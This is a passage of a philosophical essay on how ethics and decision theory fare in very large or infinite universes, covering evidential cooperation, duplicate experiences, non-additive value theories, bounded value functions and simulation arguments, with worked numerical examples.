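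Causal theorists can ignore this argument, since their choice would not affect the other gambles. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe may still move them towards risk neutrality for a different reason. Wilkinson leaves open what to conclude from the argument. Someone who is sure that it is reasonable to save one life for certain rather than take the gamble could treat the argument as a reason to reject the evidential theory.

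### Cooperating with people who want different things

If evidence about distant choices counts, it may also cover the choices of people who don't share your values. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. She can reduce it slightly, gaining one unit by her own standards, or do something worth 100 units by the standards of distant strangers who care about art and discovery. Some of those strangers can likewise do a little for their own values or much more to reduce suffering. If she and they reason alike, her choice to help them is evidence that they choose to reduce suffering, so she can expect the world to be better by her own standards if she helps them.

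According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), such evidence counts in evidential decision theory, in a newer rival called functional decision theory, and in some unusual versions of causal decision theory. Standard causal theorists won't cooperate on the basis of this evidence, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that it would be foolish to cooperate with them, since they wouldn't cooperate in return.

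The link is also weaker than between copies. An exact copy of you is bound to reason as you do, but a stranger with other values may never have thought about the question. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents might not be correlated with us on this decision at all, and relies on the size of the universe to make up for it. Even then, you would have to guess what the strangers want. The idea remains a minority interest and is not currently a research priority at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the institute's *Overview* of the subject.

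Cooperation of this kind changes little for someone deciding whether to help Ayumi. It matters mainly when the best act by that person's own standards differs from the best act by the standards of many distant people.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruists who are unsure which decision theory is right should usually act on evidential decision theory, even if they think it is probably false.

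The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put ten doses in box B if they expected you to take only that box, and none otherwise. On the causal theory, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. On the evidential theory, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8.

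Suppose you have 99 per cent confidence in the causal theory and 1 per cent in the evidential one. If you weigh each theory's verdict by your confidence in it, the case for taking both boxes outweighs the case for taking one by 0.99 to 0.088. To reverse this, the stakes on the evidential theory would have to be 11.25 times as high. They can be that high if other people face similar choices. If your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such people are enough, because 1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25. The number of people doesn't change the stakes on the causal theory. MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a modest number, citing an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

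It seems that you ought, in some sense, to take your uncertainty between the theories into account. MacAskill and colleagues defend this against the objection that you should simply follow whichever theory is true. They imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is right and costs $5. Under either theory alone, you should keep the $5 and make the choice that theory favours. Yet with up to ten lives at stake, it seems reckless not to buy the book. The example doesn't show that you should account for your uncertainty by multiplying stakes by confidence.

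Another worry is that measuring both theories in lives saved biases the comparison, because adding more people then always seems to favour the evidential theory. MacAskill and colleagues give a counterexample in which you have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but whose winnings go to a cause that cancels out half of your good work. The stakes are $10,000 on the causal theory and $4,800 on the evidential one.

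The example raises a further difficulty, because the universe may contain many people who reason like you and want the opposite. On the evidential theory, the wager depends on how many of each kind you should expect. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the true numbers balanced exactly, but if you had no idea which kind was more common, the good news about people who share your aims and the bad news about those who oppose them would cancel out in your expectations, and the wager would lose its force. It survives if people who reason like you are more likely to want what you want.

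MacAskill and colleagues apply the wager to an infinite universe by comparing the expected values of the two acts within larger and larger regions around you, much as the expansionist rule compares worlds. Comparing total doses would not distinguish the acts, because infinitely many doses reach patients whether everyone takes one box or both.

As the region grows, the stakes on the evidential theory grow without limit, while those on the causal theory stay at one life, so any confidence in the evidential theory above zero is enough to decide the choice in its favor. If your confidence were one in a trillion, you would need a region with about 114 billion exact copies of you, and an infinite universe contains such a region. Someone almost certain that the causal theory is true could then never act on it when the two theories disagreed. MacAskill and colleagues count this as a strength, because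 the argument no longer depends on exact numbers. But letting so small a confidence decide is fanaticism about decision theories, and anyone who refuses to let a tiny chance of infinite value override everything else has the same reason to refuse here. The comparison would also change if each act had infinitely many effects, because the stakes on the causal theory could then be unlimited too.

Comparing growing regions also conflicts with the Pareto principle for people, as it did in Hotel Hilbert. Suppose most people whose choices are linked to yours tend to do what you do, and a minority tend to do the opposite. Taking both boxes would become the better choice if we moved everyone whom the minority might save closer to you than everyone whom the majority might save. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about infinite universes to people who want to avoid the widespread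 incomparability that Askell derived from that principle.

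## What one more good thing is worth in a very large universe

Many of the arguments so far assume that value is additive, so that saving a life adds the same amount of good however many other lives there are. Views that rank worlds by average welfare, or by how varied their inhabitants are, reject this assumption. On these views, the marginal value of a good thing (the value it adds to what already exists) depends on the background population, which is all the beings whose number and welfare a choice doesn't affect. In a big world that population is enormous or infinite, so the value of helping Ayumi might depend on people in galaxies you can never reach.

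### Whether an exact duplicate adds anything

Suppose that two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are then two experiences, or only one that happens to have two physical bases. Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. (This isn't a question about personal identity, since one person might have two experiences at once.)

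If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so its pain would be no reason to object to making the copy. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else.

In a big world, every possible brain state exists somewhere else, so if Unification were true, nobody could ever cause a pain or a pleasure. The total amount of happiness might be finite, because there may be only finitely many different experiences to add up, but it would also be fixed. You couldn't raise it by helping Ayumi, because the universe would contain both her relief and her continued suffering whatever you did. Bostrom takes this as a reason to accept Duplication.

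Bruno, a contributor to an internet mailing list, called this "wishful thinking" and suggested that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others. Turchin argues in *Back to the Future* that if lucky copies of everyone already exist, making more of them changes only how measure is distributed. Both replies make it matter how common an experience is, so they give up the idea that a duplicate adds nothing. Bruno's charge is fair if the number of experiences is a matter of fact. But Bostrom suggests that the meaning of "two experiences" may partly consist in its implications for ethics and evidence.

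The argument from evidence doesn't depend on what we want to be true about ethics. We believe the background radiation left over from the Big Bang is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero because instruments give that reading. In a big world, some observers get a faulty reading of 3.1 degrees. We can still trust our reading if accurate readings vastly outnumber faulty ones. But if Unification is true, each possible experience of reading an instrument occurs exactly once, and there are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7. Our own reading would then be no evidence of the actual temperature.

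Unification also has odd consequences for individuals. If your brain entered a state at 10:32 tonight that no other brain had ever been in, it might start to produce an experience of its own, then stop two minutes later when it returned to a more common state.

In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) reaches a conclusion close to Unification. He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person has had both bodies all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom answers that such cases don't count against Duplication, because at every stage there are two brains and an experience for each, whichever person we assign them to.

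Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines an engineer who splits every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise, slides insulation between the halves and then moves them apart. Both halves go on running the same program. Bostrom argues that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs. On this account, the number of experiences depends on how many processes could run independently, not on how much matter they use.

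Two experiences might not be worth twice as much as one. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this as an ethical question separate from whether there are two experiences at all.

### Views that value variety

Suppose two worlds have the same vast number of people. In the first, everybody leads an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. In the second, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has more total and average welfare, and everyone in it is equally well off, but many people would think it worse. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, develops a theory that implies the second world is worse.

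The theory sorts experiences into types and limits how much value each type can contribute. In a simplified version, x units of happiness of one type are worth x/(x + 1). The first unit is worth ½, the second adds ⅙ and the third adds 1/12, and the total for that type never exceeds 1. A unit of a completely different type would add another ½.

In the full theory, an experience also reduces how much value similar types can add, so near-duplicates lose value almost as much as exact duplicates do. Under Unification, by contrast, changing the colour of one object in the background would make a copied experience count in full. The limits on value are meant to be very high. MacAskill says in replies to comments on *The Saturation View* that a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, and that the value falls off only when there are huge numbers of similar lives.

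In a big world, there are huge numbers of every kind of life. On the saturation view, if each type of experience occurs infinitely often, each has already reached its limit, and adding more happiness doesn't make the world better. MacAskill accepts in the Forethought paper that this "may well be the world we live in". A reader of MacAskill's replies adds that the problem is worse for this view than for additive views. Someone who holds an additive view can still call a local change good in itself, even if infinite totals are hard to compare, whereas on the saturation view its goodness depends on what exists elsewhere.

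MacAskill's preferred remedy is to measure the amount of each type with hyperreal numbers, so that an infinite amount still leaves a little room. If I is the infinite amount of some type of happiness, one more unit raises its value by

1/((I + 1)(I + 2)) ≈ 1/I²

which is infinitesimal but greater than zero. Making Ayumi happier would then be an improvement. But because the gain depends on the square of I, rarity becomes extremely important. If one pleasure is a thousand times rarer than another, an extra unit of it adds about a million times as much value. In a small world with high limits, neither pleasure would be near its limit and the two would count almost equally.

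A different objection is that variety benefits nobody. *The Reified Referent* rejects the idea that a change can improve the world without benefiting any individual. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or the natural environment for its own sake already accepts such improvements. This reply defends the view's coherence, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only welfare matters.

Suffering is harder to account for. If its total badness is also limited, then once there is enough suffering, any amount more of the same kinds makes the world almost no worse, and a single barely good life could outweigh the addition. In a very large universe, there would already be enough suffering of every kind for this to apply. If the badness of suffering has no limit, the problems of fanaticism and infinite totals return. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against the view.

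Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, discounts duplicates for a different reason. The proposal concerns what an agent, particularly an AI system that people can copy, has reason to care about. Each being's welfare counts in proportion to how much of the agent's "pattern" of memories, values and traits it carries. In the simplest version, all the carriers of a given memory or trait share the credit for it equally. If there are n identical copies, each with welfare w, the agent's interest in them is

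n × (1/n) × w = w

however many copies there are. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of a thousand identical copies of an AI to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*.

The formula covers all beings that have welfare, wherever they are. If the universe contained a trillion copies of you, your own welfare would count for a trillionth as much in your own interest as it otherwise would, and with infinitely many copies it would count for nothing. Hendrycks offers the formula only as a starting point, but it would have to exclude distant copies to be useful in a very large universe.

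### Average welfare with a large background

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that when the background population is large, this view and one that adds up welfare lead to similar choices, even though the two seem very different.

Suppose there are N background lives with an average welfare of w, and you can add n lives with an average of u. The average changes by

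(Nw + nu)/(N + n) − w = n(u − w)/(N + n)

If N is much larger than n, this is about n(u − w)/N. Since N is the same for all your options, you can rank them by n(u − w). Twice as many new lives add about twice as much value. Critical-level utilitarianism works the same way, adding up how far each life is above or below a threshold, which here is the background average w.

If you instead raise the welfare of n existing people by d each, the average rises by about nd/N, and the threshold drops out.

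Tarsney and Thomas give the example of ten billion people with a welfare of 1. You can raise them all to 2, or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If no one else exists, the first option gives an average of 2, which the second can't match however many people it creates. But suppose there is also a background population, unaffected by the choice, with an average welfare of zero, and the second option creates 100 billion people. Total welfare is then 20 billion under the first option and 160 billion under the second. The second option gives the higher average if the background population is larger than about 4.3 billion.

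To find this number, let S be the total by which the people in an option are above the threshold, and m the number of those people. The average is then w + S/(N + m). If option 1 has the larger S, it also has the higher average when

N > (m₁S₂ − m₂S₁)/(S₁ − S₂)

How large the background must be therefore depends on the choice. A few times the size of the affected population may be enough, but the background may need to be much larger if the options have nearly the same S.

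This result is awkward for people who adopt average utilitarianism to avoid the "repugnant conclusion", which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. With a background average of zero, average utilitarianism implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a given number of excellent ones. A positive average creates a different problem. If the background average is 5, adding ten people with a welfare of −5 scores −100, while adding a thousand people with a welfare of 4 scores −1,000. With more than a hundred background lives, it is better on this view to add the ten people who suffer than the thousand whose lives are good.

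### Other views that behave like sums

The result covers several other views.

| View | How it ranks worlds | What it approaches as the background grows |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Average welfare | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the threshold |
| Variable value views | Average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off | The same |
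| Two-factor egalitarianism | Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | A sum that usually gives extra weight to the worse off |
| Bounded rank discounting | A sum that gives less weight to better-off people, but never less than a fixed minimum | Total utilitarianism |
| Geometric rank discounting | A sum in which the weights shrink towards zero | Absolute priority for the worse off |

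Variable value views are a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. On these views, an extra happy life adds a lot of value when the population is small but little when it is large. If the background population is already large, changes in population size hardly matter, so these views behave like average utilitarianism.

On an egalitarian view, the weight of a benefit depends on how well off the recipient is compared with the background population. Suppose we measure value by taking total welfare and subtracting, for each person, a quarter of the average gap in welfare between two people. If the background is large, an extra unit of welfare counts as 1.5 for someone worse off than everyone in it and 0.5 for someone better off than everyone in it. Because the weights depend only on how people compare with the background, you can add up the weighted benefits as if the view were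 additive.

Geometric rank discounting is the exception. Suppose that each person's welfare counts 0.9 times as much as that of the next worse-off person. You can add either two people with a welfare of 99, or one with 98 and one with 1,000. Without a background population, the second option is far better. With a background population of 86 or more people who all have a welfare of 100, the first is better, because so many people rank below the person at 1,000 that this person's welfare hardly counts. Tarsney and Thomas see such results as a reason to doubt this view.

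### How large the background is

Fewer than ten billion humans are alive today, and about 100 billion have ever lived. Most of the known background is animals. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. If animals count for less because of their smaller brains and shorter lives, the mammals still amount to about 10¹³ human lives.

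These numbers are large compared with the number of people most choices affect, but perhaps not compared with the number who might live in the future. If the human population stayed at its present size until the Earth became uninhabitable, about 10¹⁷ people would live. If humanity settled other galaxies, there might be 10⁵² lives. But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilizations are common throughout it, at least 99 per cent of them are beyond the reach of anything we do.

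Tarsney and Thomas calculate what this means for a choice between present welfare and human survival. Suppose that ten billion people now have an average welfare of 1, that 10¹⁷ future people would have an average of 2, and that there is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent those future people from existing. With no background lives, average utilitarianism implies that the present generation should give up at most two billionths of a unit of average welfare to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. With 10¹³ background lives at an average of zero, the maximum is four millionths of a unit. With 10²⁰, it is 0.02 units, or 2 per cent of the present generation's welfare, which is what critical-level utilitarianism implies.

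These answers depend on the background average, which nobody knows. Most wild animals die young, so if they make up most of the background population, the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. If advanced civilizations make up most of it, the average could be very high or very low. If the average were above 2, preventing the catastrophe would make the world worse according to average utilitarianism.

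An average utilitarian could avoid all this by ignoring everyone outside the region their acts can affect. But Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who follow this rule can work against each other. In their example, Ann must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live afterwards. Bob will then create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6.

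If Ann creates the person with 0, Bob counts only the people he can create, so he creates the one with 6, and the average in Ann's future is 3. If she creates the person with −1, Bob creates the three people with 5 to bring up the average, which makes it 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person with −1. Both would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob. They have the same values and the same information, but following the rule leads them to a worse result.

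### What an infinite background requires

No finite number of lives can change the average of an infinite population. But when the background population is a finite number N, the effects of two acts can keep a fixed ratio as N grows, even though both effects shrink towards zero. If one act adds 10 units above the threshold and another adds 30, the second does about three times as much good for any large finite N.

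Tarsney and Thomas therefore suggest that when two infinite worlds differ in only finitely many lives, we could compare those lives using the additive view that the theory approaches. Average utilitarianism doesn't imply this extra principle, because the two worlds have the same average.

The principle also needs a background average, which raises the same problems as value density. If the average keeps moving between −⅓ and ⅓ as the region grows, there is no single threshold, so we can't say whether adding a life with welfare 0.1 is an improvement.

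We can still say that helping Ayumi is better than walking on. She exists whether or not you help her, so the threshold makes no difference. On an egalitarian view, the weight of her gain may depend on the share of the background population that is worse off than she is, and that share may also be undefined. But if that view always gives some weight to one person's gain, helping her is still better.

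### Bounded value functions

A bounded value function limits how good an outcome can be. This prevents fanaticism about enormous goods, but it also makes people cautious. Suppose that x units of good have a value of V(x) = x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. You can add one unit for certain or take a 50% chance of adding three. The gamble adds 1.5 units on average, but if nothing else of value exists, it is worth only ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, while the sure unit is worth 0.5.

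Now suppose the universe already contains 999 units that you can't affect. The table shows how much each option adds under this function and under another bounded function, V(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

| Value function | Background | A sure unit adds | A half chance of three adds | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/(x + 1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Sure unit |
| x/(x + 1) | 999 | 0.000000999 | 0.000001496 | Gamble |
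| 1 − e^(−x) | 0 | 0.632 | 0.475 | Sure unit |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 999 | 0.632 × e^(−999) | 0.475 × e^(−999) | Sure unit |

Both functions flatten as x grows, but caution depends on how quickly the slope changes relative to the slope itself. Economists measure this with −V″/V′, where V′ is the slope and V″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For x/(x + 1), the measure is 2/(x + 1), which falls from 2 with no background to 0.002 with a background of 999. At that point, three more units hardly change the slope, so the function is almost a straight line and the option with the higher average is better. In this example, any background above 2 makes the gamble better.

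For 1 − e^(−x), the measure is 1 everywhere. With a background of B, adding x units increases the value by

e^(−B) × (1 − e^(−x))

The background multiplies every possible gain by the same number, so it can't change which option is better. For the same reason, the function 1 − 2^(−v) ranked the sure option higher for any finite number of copies who all make the same choice.

All this assumes that you know how large the background is. If you don't, small universes have a disproportionate influence on the decision, because one more unit adds far more value to them. Under the first function, if the background is either 999 units or nothing, a chance of about four in a million that it is nothing is enough to make the sure unit the better choice. Under the second, a one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of adding a unit to an empty universe counts for more than the certainty of adding one to a universe that already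 has 999. A bound that rules out fanaticism about enormous goods can therefore lead to fanaticism about very small universes.

If the background contains infinite good, no act can raise V, but you could again compare the ratios of small gains in V as a finite background grows. If V is x/(x + 1), you end up adding up the good each option does, and if V is 1 − e^(−x), your caution stays the same.

### Bounds on the universe and bounds on one's own difference

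Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss these bounds in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They ask how hard it would be for humanity to achieve most of the value it could. On an additive view, it would be very hard, because about 20 billion galaxies are within our reach. Even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

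Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the most natural bound on value applies to the whole universe. If the universe is vast and has many other civilizations, humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, they argue, the value function is nearly a straight line, so the bounded view is additive in practice. This bound therefore may not make the target easier to hit, even though a good enough society in one solar system might seem close to the limit.

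Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion holds for x/(x + 1), but not for every bounded value function V. It requires −V″/V′ to become small as the background grows. For V(x) = 1 − e^(−x), that ratio is always 1, so the slope can fall sharply over a change that is tiny compared with the background.

Where the argument succeeds, the bound no longer prevents the gambles it was meant to prevent. Suppose you can guarantee a happy society that lasts for a very long time but stays in our solar system. The alternative is a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly perfect future across billions of galaxies, with human extinction otherwise. An additive view ranks the gamble far higher, and so does a view that bounds the value of the whole universe but is additive in practice.

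To avoid this, we could put the bound on the difference that humanity makes. Distant civilizations then don't affect the calculation, even if there are infinitely many. But we might have to choose an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either nothing or 2 units of good, with equal probability. One project would add 2 units in either case. Another would add 5 units if the rest of the universe is empty and none otherwise.

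The first project leaves the universe with 2 or 4 units of good, and the second leaves it with 2 or 5, each with a probability of one half. Anyone who cares only about how much good the universe contains should choose the second. But suppose we apply x/(x + 1) to the difference each project makes. The first project is certain to add 2 units, so it is worth 2/3. The second has a one-half chance of adding 5 units and otherwise adds nothing, so it is worth only ½ × 5/6, or about 0.42. Philosophers call this ranking a violation of stochastic dominance.

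If we bound the difference we make, we also have to decide how to combine good and bad. If one unit is the good in a happy society around a single star, that society is worth ½, halfway to the limit. Suppose a civilization spans 10²² stars, with happy societies around all but one, where the suffering is as bad as one happy society is good. If we apply the function to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −½, so the suffering around one star cancels half the value of the whole civilization.

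If we subtract the bad from the good first, the suffering makes almost no difference. Suppose galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of suffering, so that the total is zero, the same as if humanity had died out. Adding one happy society around one more star would then raise the value from 0 to ½, so a future with a million galaxies of suffering would count as half as good as the best possible one.

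## Acting when one may be a simulated copy

Copies of you in distant galaxies face the same stakes as you, since a rescue there does as much good as a rescue here. This may not be true of a copy inside a computer. Its simulation might be shut off at any time, the people around it might be crude imitations, and someone might be watching it. If advanced civilizations run many simulations of people like us, as the simulation argument allows, simulated copies could far outnumber the rest. You can't tell from the inside whether you are simulated, but the payoff of each of your acts depends on it.

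### A simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) works through a version of Newcomb's problem with only two copies of you. As before, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 box behind. Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail to be right almost every time. If such a simulation is conscious, two people seem to themselves to be standing in front of the boxes, and you could be either of them.

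Suppose you give each possibility a probability of one half. If you are the real chooser, the predictor has already filled the boxes, so leaving the second one costs you $1,000. If you are the simulated chooser, your decision determines what the predictor will put in the opaque box, so taking only that box gains the real chooser $1,000,000. The average gain from taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

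Causal decision theory, which normally recommends taking both boxes, therefore recommends taking one, as does evidential decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, the gain from taking one box is about $999,000 if the predictor is almost perfect, because your choice is also evidence of what the other chooser does.

The causal theory's answer depends on whether the simulated chooser cares about the real one. The simulation will presumably end soon after the decision, so a simulated chooser who cares only about herself has nothing to gain either way. Only the possibility of being real then matters, so the causal theory recommends taking both boxes and the evidential theory recommends taking one, as usual. A little concern for the real chooser changes the causal answer. If the simulated chooser values the real one's money c times as much as she would value her own, the causal theory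 recommends one box whenever c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or c is above 0.001.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulated chooser not to care about the real one, since they have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which she is. Neal also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. This second argument goes too far. Most of us care about our future selves as continuations of who we are now, and the real chooser's future doesn't continue the simulated chooser's life. But it would be strange for the simulated chooser to care less than a thousandth as much about someone so similar as she does about herself.

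Copies can sometimes do better by choosing at random than by all doing the same thing. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every chooser takes both boxes with a probability of about one in 6,000, the real chooser gains about 17 cents on average from the second box. The risk that at least two simulated choosers take both boxes costs about 8 cents on average, which leaves a tiny net gain.

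### Short-lived copies and the far future

Neal's simulated chooser matters because her decision affects the world outside the simulation, but most simulated people might affect only one another. The researcher Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) that this possibility makes shaping the far future less valuable relative to helping people and animals now.

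The argument starts from how much computing power simulations need. An advanced civilization might use computers the size of planets, and simulating one of those would probably take a computer at least as large. The computing power needed for one simulation that includes such a civilization could instead run a great many that stop before it develops. So if you are simulated, your world will probably end before the far future arrives. A project to shape that future would then achieve nothing, but a kindness to Ayumi could still do some good before the simulation ended.

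Let a long-run project be worth a million times as much as helping Ayumi, but only outside simulations. For each unsimulated copy of you, let there be N short-lived simulated ones. If you are equally likely to be any of these copies, the chance that you are unsimulated is 1/(1 + N). Measured in kindnesses, the project has an expected value of

1,000,000/(1 + N)

and helping Ayumi has a value of 1 wherever you are.

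| Simulated copies for each unsimulated one | Value of the project, in kindnesses | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | Project |
| 1,000 | About 999 | Project |
| 999,999 | 1 | Neither |
| 10,000,000 | About 0.1 | Kindness |

Tomasik quotes a remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution. The reason given is that your actions matter a lot if you are right. By this arithmetic, the advice is good if there are a thousand false Napoleons for each real one, but not if there are ten million.

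You can also decide for all your copies at once, as in class action. If they all choose the project, only the unsimulated copy achieves anything, and the total is 1,000,000. If they all help, 1 + N Ayumis are better off. The ratio is again 1,000,000/(1 + N), because reasoning from credence divides both totals by the number of copies. When you reason from credence as a single copy, the project loses value because it will probably achieve nothing, whereas when you decide for all the copies, the project keeps its full value and helping gains value because so many copies do it.

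### When the two methods disagree

The methods can come apart if you don't know N. Suppose you think it equally likely that there are no simulated copies and that there are ten million. A single copy would calculate

project: ½ × 1,000,000 + ½ × 0.1 ≈ 500,000

kindness: 1

while someone deciding for all the copies would calculate

project: 1,000,000

kindness: ½ × 1 + ½ × 10,000,001 = 5,000,001

The project is half a million times better than kindness by the first method and five times worse by the second. Tomasik accepts the second method, and so denies that the argument requires us to be nearly certain that we are simulated. In this example, kindness is the better choice if the chance of ten million simulated copies is more than about 10 per cent.

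The first calculation assumes that your existence tells you nothing about N. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends the "self-indication assumption", which makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of people it implies are in your position. On this assumption, your chance of being unsimulated falls to one in 5,000,001. The project is then worth about 0.2 kindnesses, so the two methods agree again. (If you made this adjustment and also decided for all your copies, you would count them twice, and kindness would win by ten to one.)

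Under this assumption, if God tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and a million on tails, each person who wakes up should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. This consequence is strange, but Carlsmith is inclined to accept it.

The methods can also disagree if the simulated people can't tell they are simulated but don't decide exactly as the unsimulated person does. Suppose a thousand simulated people all decide alike, while the one unsimulated person decides independently. Tomasik would treat the two ways of deciding as equally likely to be yours, which again makes the project about 999 times better. But if you treat the 1,001 people as equally likely to be you, and then count everyone who decides as you do, the options are almost exactly tied. Tomasik admits confusion about how to reason in such cases.

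### How large the effect might be

In the simple example, the value of the project and the number of simulations are separate. Tomasik's fuller model connects them, because a civilization with more computing power can support more people and run more simulations. The model uses four quantities to compare efforts to influence the far future with efforts to help people and animals now.

| Quantity | What it measures | Tomasik's rough figure |
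|---|---|---|
| T | How much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future, where feelings may be more intense and easier to control | 10,000 |
| D | A discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future | 1/1,000 |
| F | The share of far-future experience that occurs in detailed simulations of planets about to settle space | 1/1,000,000 |
| e | Experience on Earth in the next century or two, as a share of all far-future experience | Below 10⁻³⁰ |

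The value of far-future work divided by the value of short-term work is

T × D/(e + F)

If nobody ran simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10/10⁻³⁰, or 10³¹. If F is one in a million, the ratio is about 10 million. Simulations therefore reduce the ratio by a factor of at least 10²⁴, but it still strongly favors far-future work. A larger future would barely change the ratio, because e is already negligible beside F.

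Tomasik says that other plausible figures could favour short-term work. They would do so only if T × D were less than F, which can't be more than 1 because it is a share. With T × D at 10, far-future work would be better even if all the experience in the far future took place in simulated Earths. Short-term work is therefore favoured only if the far future is also very hard to influence. It may be, because we are less sure whether our efforts will do good or harm in the long run, and because later generations may undo them. Tomasik's discount combines both reasons.

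### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson argues that we should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might be in, so even a small chance of being simulated should influence us a little. Since nobody knows what the simulation would be for, he reasons from the simulations people create today and suggests that most would be for entertainment.

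Someone in the future might simulate a party at the turn of the millennium so that one person from their time can attend. The simulation might last one night and include only the people in the building and perhaps a few others nearby. If the visitor got bored, the simulation might end early. If the visitor went for a walk, the program might erase the other guests and create people in the street instead. A simulated guest who wanted to live longer should keep the party fun and discourage anyone from leaving. She would have no reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end before she retired and would not include Ethiopia.

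We can't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the possibilities tend to have similar implications for how to act. He suggests living more for today, because your world may end early, and caring less about distant people, because they may be crude fakes. He also suggests being entertaining, taking part in pivotal events and keeping famous people interested in you, since the simulators may be playing them. It also helps if your world looks likely to become rich, as the simulators' own world did, and if you behave in ways they would praise. If every simulation instead reproduced all of history, including the future, only people who wanted to influence or impress the "real" world would have a reason to change their behaviour.

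In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that these considerations are "quite weak" and that others partly outweigh them. To a first approximation, we should do what we would do anyway, such as brushing our teeth and being kind. For example, if you think there is a 20 per cent chance that your world will end before you retire, saving is worth a fifth less than you thought, which is rarely enough reason to stop.

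The advice also depends on what the simulation is for. The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. Someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few simulations of it, while a researcher who wants to know what caused the war needs many, with different starting conditions. Being amusing would not help anyone in a research simulation. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) makes a similar point against Hanson. It proposes a worldview for AI systems in which our simulation exists to train minds for the world outside.

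Caring less about others is the least convincing part of the advice. With the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth, simulators could run about seven billion simulations of you alone, but Tomasik doubts that many would want to. Your friends would also be hard to fake convincingly without simulating them, and so would their friends. Even if you have N simulated copies and half of them meet an Ayumi with no experiences, helping her is worth 1 + N/2 across all your copies. The number of simulated copies at which helping her becomes worth more than the project rises only from about one million to about two million.

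### Simulations that depend on what people decide

The number of simulations may depend on whether long-run projects succeed, since a civilization that dies out won't run any. Suppose each civilization contains one unsimulated copy of you, and projects like yours succeed with probability q. A success is worth V kindnesses, and each civilization that succeeds goes on to simulate M short-lived copies of you. There are then qM simulated copies for each unsimulated one, and the value of the project relative to kindness is

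qV/(1 + qM)

which is always less than V/M. If V is 100 million and M is a billion, the project is worth less than a tenth of a kindness whatever its chance of success. Pessimism about civilization doesn't help it. If projects like this rarely succeed, you are less likely to be simulated, but yours is also less likely to succeed. If M is only 10 million, the project is better as long as its chance of success is above about one in 90 million.

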